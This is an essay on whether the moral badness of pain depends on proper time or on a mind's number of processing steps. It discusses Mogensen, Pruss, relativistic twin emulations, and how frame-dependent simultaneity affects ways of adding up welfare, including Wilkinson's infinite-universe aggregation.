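Jason Schukraft, who studied animals' experience of time at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defended subjective time by comparing length with intensity. He argued that an electric shock matters because of how painful it feels rather than how strong the current is, and that it is unclear why length should be different. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience*, a summary of his working paper, Mogensen replies that the strength of the current corresponds to how long a hand stays on a hot stove. He thinks we should count how long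 the burning sensation lasts, which a clock can measure. Schukraft had given a 70 per cent chance that animal species differ in the rate of their experience in ways that matter morally. Mogensen puts the chance at 10 to 30 per cent, though he doesn't consider his view very stable.

### One second and two

Mogensen asks us to imagine a mind that exists for one second and feels a constant pain throughout. Its memory reaches back only a few milliseconds, so it can't recall when the pain began. In a second case, the same mind exists for two seconds in the same constant pain. The function f(t) = 2t pairs every moment of the shorter life with one moment of the longer, and the mind couldn't tell at any of these moments which life it was in. Mogensen thinks the two-second pain must still be worse, because it is exactly like the other at every point but lasts twice as long.

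Neither mind can look back, so the longer pain can't be worse by seeming longer in retrospect. That makes the case awkward for anyone who ties a pain's badness to Lee's retrospective length. But it doesn't favour proper time over process count. If both minds run at the same rate, the second goes through twice as many steps, and its pain is worse on either view. Because the experience itself doesn't change, a supporter of the process-count view only has to count the underlying steps, such as the firing of nerve cells, rather than changes in the experience.

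To separate the views, suppose the two-second mind is the one-second mind running at half speed. The function f now pairs each step with its slower copy, so the two minds go through the same number of steps. Only a defender of proper time has to say that the longer pain is worse. Many people will be less sure that it is worse here than in Mogensen's original case, which didn't mention speed.

The answer may also depend on how engineers slow the mind down. A commenter on Mogensen's summary pointed out that lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the processor's signals. The commenter thought this wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness.

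Suppose each step involves 0.2 nanoseconds of activity. At a billion steps a second, the processor waits 0.8 nanoseconds between steps, and at half that speed it waits 1.8. If pain occurs only during the activity, the one-second mind and its half-speed copy are both in pain for a total of 0.2 seconds, so a defender of proper time could agree that the pains are equally bad. As with Mogensen's flicker, this agreement holds only up to a limit, because at five billion steps a second there is no waiting left to remove.

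### Counting clock transitions

Pruss (2020), in *Slowing down pleasures and pains, once again*, starts with the video game Asteroids. If the game and the player's brain both slowed to half speed, the player would notice nothing and would get the same total enjoyment over twice the time. Yet ten minutes of a constant, moderate pleasure are obviously worth about twice as much as five.

Pruss once thought discrete time would solve the problem, but he now thinks it makes matters worse, because ten minutes contain twice as many smallest units of time as five, however slowly the brain runs. His new proposal is modeled on some processors, whose clock is a voltage that switches between high and low, with each drop from high to low counting as a tick. If something similar happens in the brain, a pain consists of a drop together with a further brain state that isn't painful on its own. The amount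 of pain in an interval then depends on how many such drops it contains. Slowing the brain makes each drop take longer but doesn't change the number of drops.

Pruss needs the further state because he worries about long ticks. The drop itself lasts longer in a drugged brain, but not in a processor with a slower clock.

On this proposal there is no pain at an instant, which Pruss expects to bother presentists, who hold that only the present exists. It also implies, though he doesn't discuss this, that if a drug made a single drop last a year, the person would have one tick's worth of pain in that year, no more than in a tick that lasts a fraction of a second. A defender of proper time will find this absurd. Pruss ignores the length of the drop because of his intuition about the slowed-down game, so his clock shows how the process-count view could be true of a brain but gives someone who doubts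 the intuition no further reason to accept the view.

### Ten years' worth of steps in six years

An emulation running at five-thirds of normal speed on the travelling twin's ship completes as many steps in six years of proper time as a normal-speed copy at home does in ten. Suppose both copies live in identical sealed virtual worlds and have a constant headache from departure to reunion.

The headaches are equally bad on the process-count view, but the traveller's is six-tenths as bad on the proper-time view. When the copies meet, they have the same memories of the headache and would complain about it in the same words.

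In the Earth's frame, everything on the ship slows to 0.6 of its normal rate. Since the traveller runs at 5/3 of normal speed on board, and 0.6 × 5/3 = 1, the copies stay in step and feel the same pain at every moment. This seems to favour the process-count view, but when drugs explained Jim's speed, matching moments favoured the proper-time view. The match also disappears in the outbound ship's frame, where the traveller runs at 5/3 of normal speed on the way out and the copy at home runs at 0.6. The principle can't decide between the two views, because it supports a different one in each case, and in this case does so in only one frame.

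The two views lead to different choices when a technician can relieve only one copy. If the technician can spare that copy its whole headache, a defender of proper time will choose the copy at home, while a supporter of the process-count view has no reason to prefer either. If the technician can offer only an hour's relief, timed by a clock beside the machine, a supporter of the process-count view will choose the traveller, because an hour on the ship covers as many steps as an hour and forty minutes at home. A defender of proper time has no preference in this case.

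A defender of proper time could still judge the headaches equally bad by supposing that the faster copy's pain is five-thirds as intense as the slower copy's, which would make up for its being shorter. Mogensen allows that a mind's speed might affect how intense its pains are, but he knows of no good evidence that it does. The copies would also rate their pain as equally intense, since the same steps produce both ratings.

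The proper-time view also has a stranger consequence. A commenter on *Utilitarianism and relativity realism* observed that if time outside a simulation were the right measure, programmers could improve a simulated world by running it slowly whenever its inhabitants were happy and fast whenever they were in pain. If engineers ran an emulation a thousand times faster during a year-long headache, the headache would be over in less than nine hours. On the proper-time view, this would prevent 99.9 per cent of the harm, though the emulation would notice nothing. A defender can reply that people often fail to notice benefits. Still, it is hard to see how the engineers have helped the emulation if its experience of the headache is the same.

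Speed may matter less to other parts of a life, such as the satisfaction of preferences. The commenter on Mogensen's working paper who imagined two identical brains running at different speeds also described two people who both want to marry and have children, and who live almost identical lives over the same period. In the commenter's view, getting what they want has about the same value for both, even if one thinks twice as fast.

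### Welfare at a time

We can add up a population's welfare in two ways. One combines the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, then combines the moments. The other adds up welfare along each life, then combines the lives.

*Timeline Utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the first method, which can use either a total or an average at each stage. Suppose someone with two units of welfare is about to die and can create a person who will have one unit. Creating the person raises the total over the timeline from two to three but lowers the average over its moments from two to one and a half. A commenter objected that, because simultaneity is relative, anyone who uses this method must choose a reference frame. People who choose different frames may disagree about what is right even if they share all their other beliefs.

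The time between two people's lives can depend on the reference frame. Suppose only two people exist, one on Earth and one on a colony that is four light years away and at rest relative to Earth. Each lives for a single day, which contains four units of welfare for the person on Earth and two for the person on the colony. In their shared rest frame, both live on the same day. In the frame of a traveller moving between them at four-fifths of the speed of light, their lives are five years and four months apart.

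In the rest frame, the total for that day is six and the average is three. In the traveller's frame, the two people are never alive together, so one day's average is four and the other's is two. The daily averages therefore add up to three in the rest frame and six in the traveller's, even if we count each person's day as one day in both frames. The daily totals add up to six in either frame.

Adding up whole lives avoids the problem, since it needs no shared present. Let Eᵢ be how well or badly off person i is, rᵢ their process rate and g the weight of a second at that rate. The total is

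W = Σᵢ ∫ Eᵢ g(rᵢ) dτᵢ

All observers agree on each integral because it follows one person's worldline. This holds whether g(r) is r, as on the process-count view, or 1, as on the proper-time view. If a year of headache at normal speed counts as −1, the copy at home and the copy on the ship together total −20 on the process-count view and −16 on the proper-time view. The average per life is therefore −10 or −8, and observers in every frame agree on that too.

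The frame also matters if later welfare counts for less. Wilkinson notes in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* that the problem affects theories that discount by date and theories concerned with how welfare is spread over time. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, moving the colonist's day by five years and four months changes its weight by about 5 per cent.

Wilkinson's main concern is a universe with infinitely many lives, where the sum of their welfare may have no definite value. One remedy is to add up welfare within larger and larger regions of spacetime, and see which of two outcomes eventually has the higher total and keeps it. Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, whose people will live happy lives for ever. A visiting spacecraft would set the planet drifting slightly, without affecting anyone's welfare. Leaving Erid alone comes out better if we draw the regions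 as circles on a spacetime diagram in the undisturbed planet's frame, but visiting comes out better if we draw them in the drifting planet's frame.

Wilkinson solves this by drawing the regions according to proper time and proper distance from a starting point, which all observers measure alike. He allows only starting points for which the difference in welfare within each region is finite. The two futures for Erid are then equally good. Proper time determines here which events to add first. The amount of welfare each event contributes is a separate input, which supporters of either view could supply.
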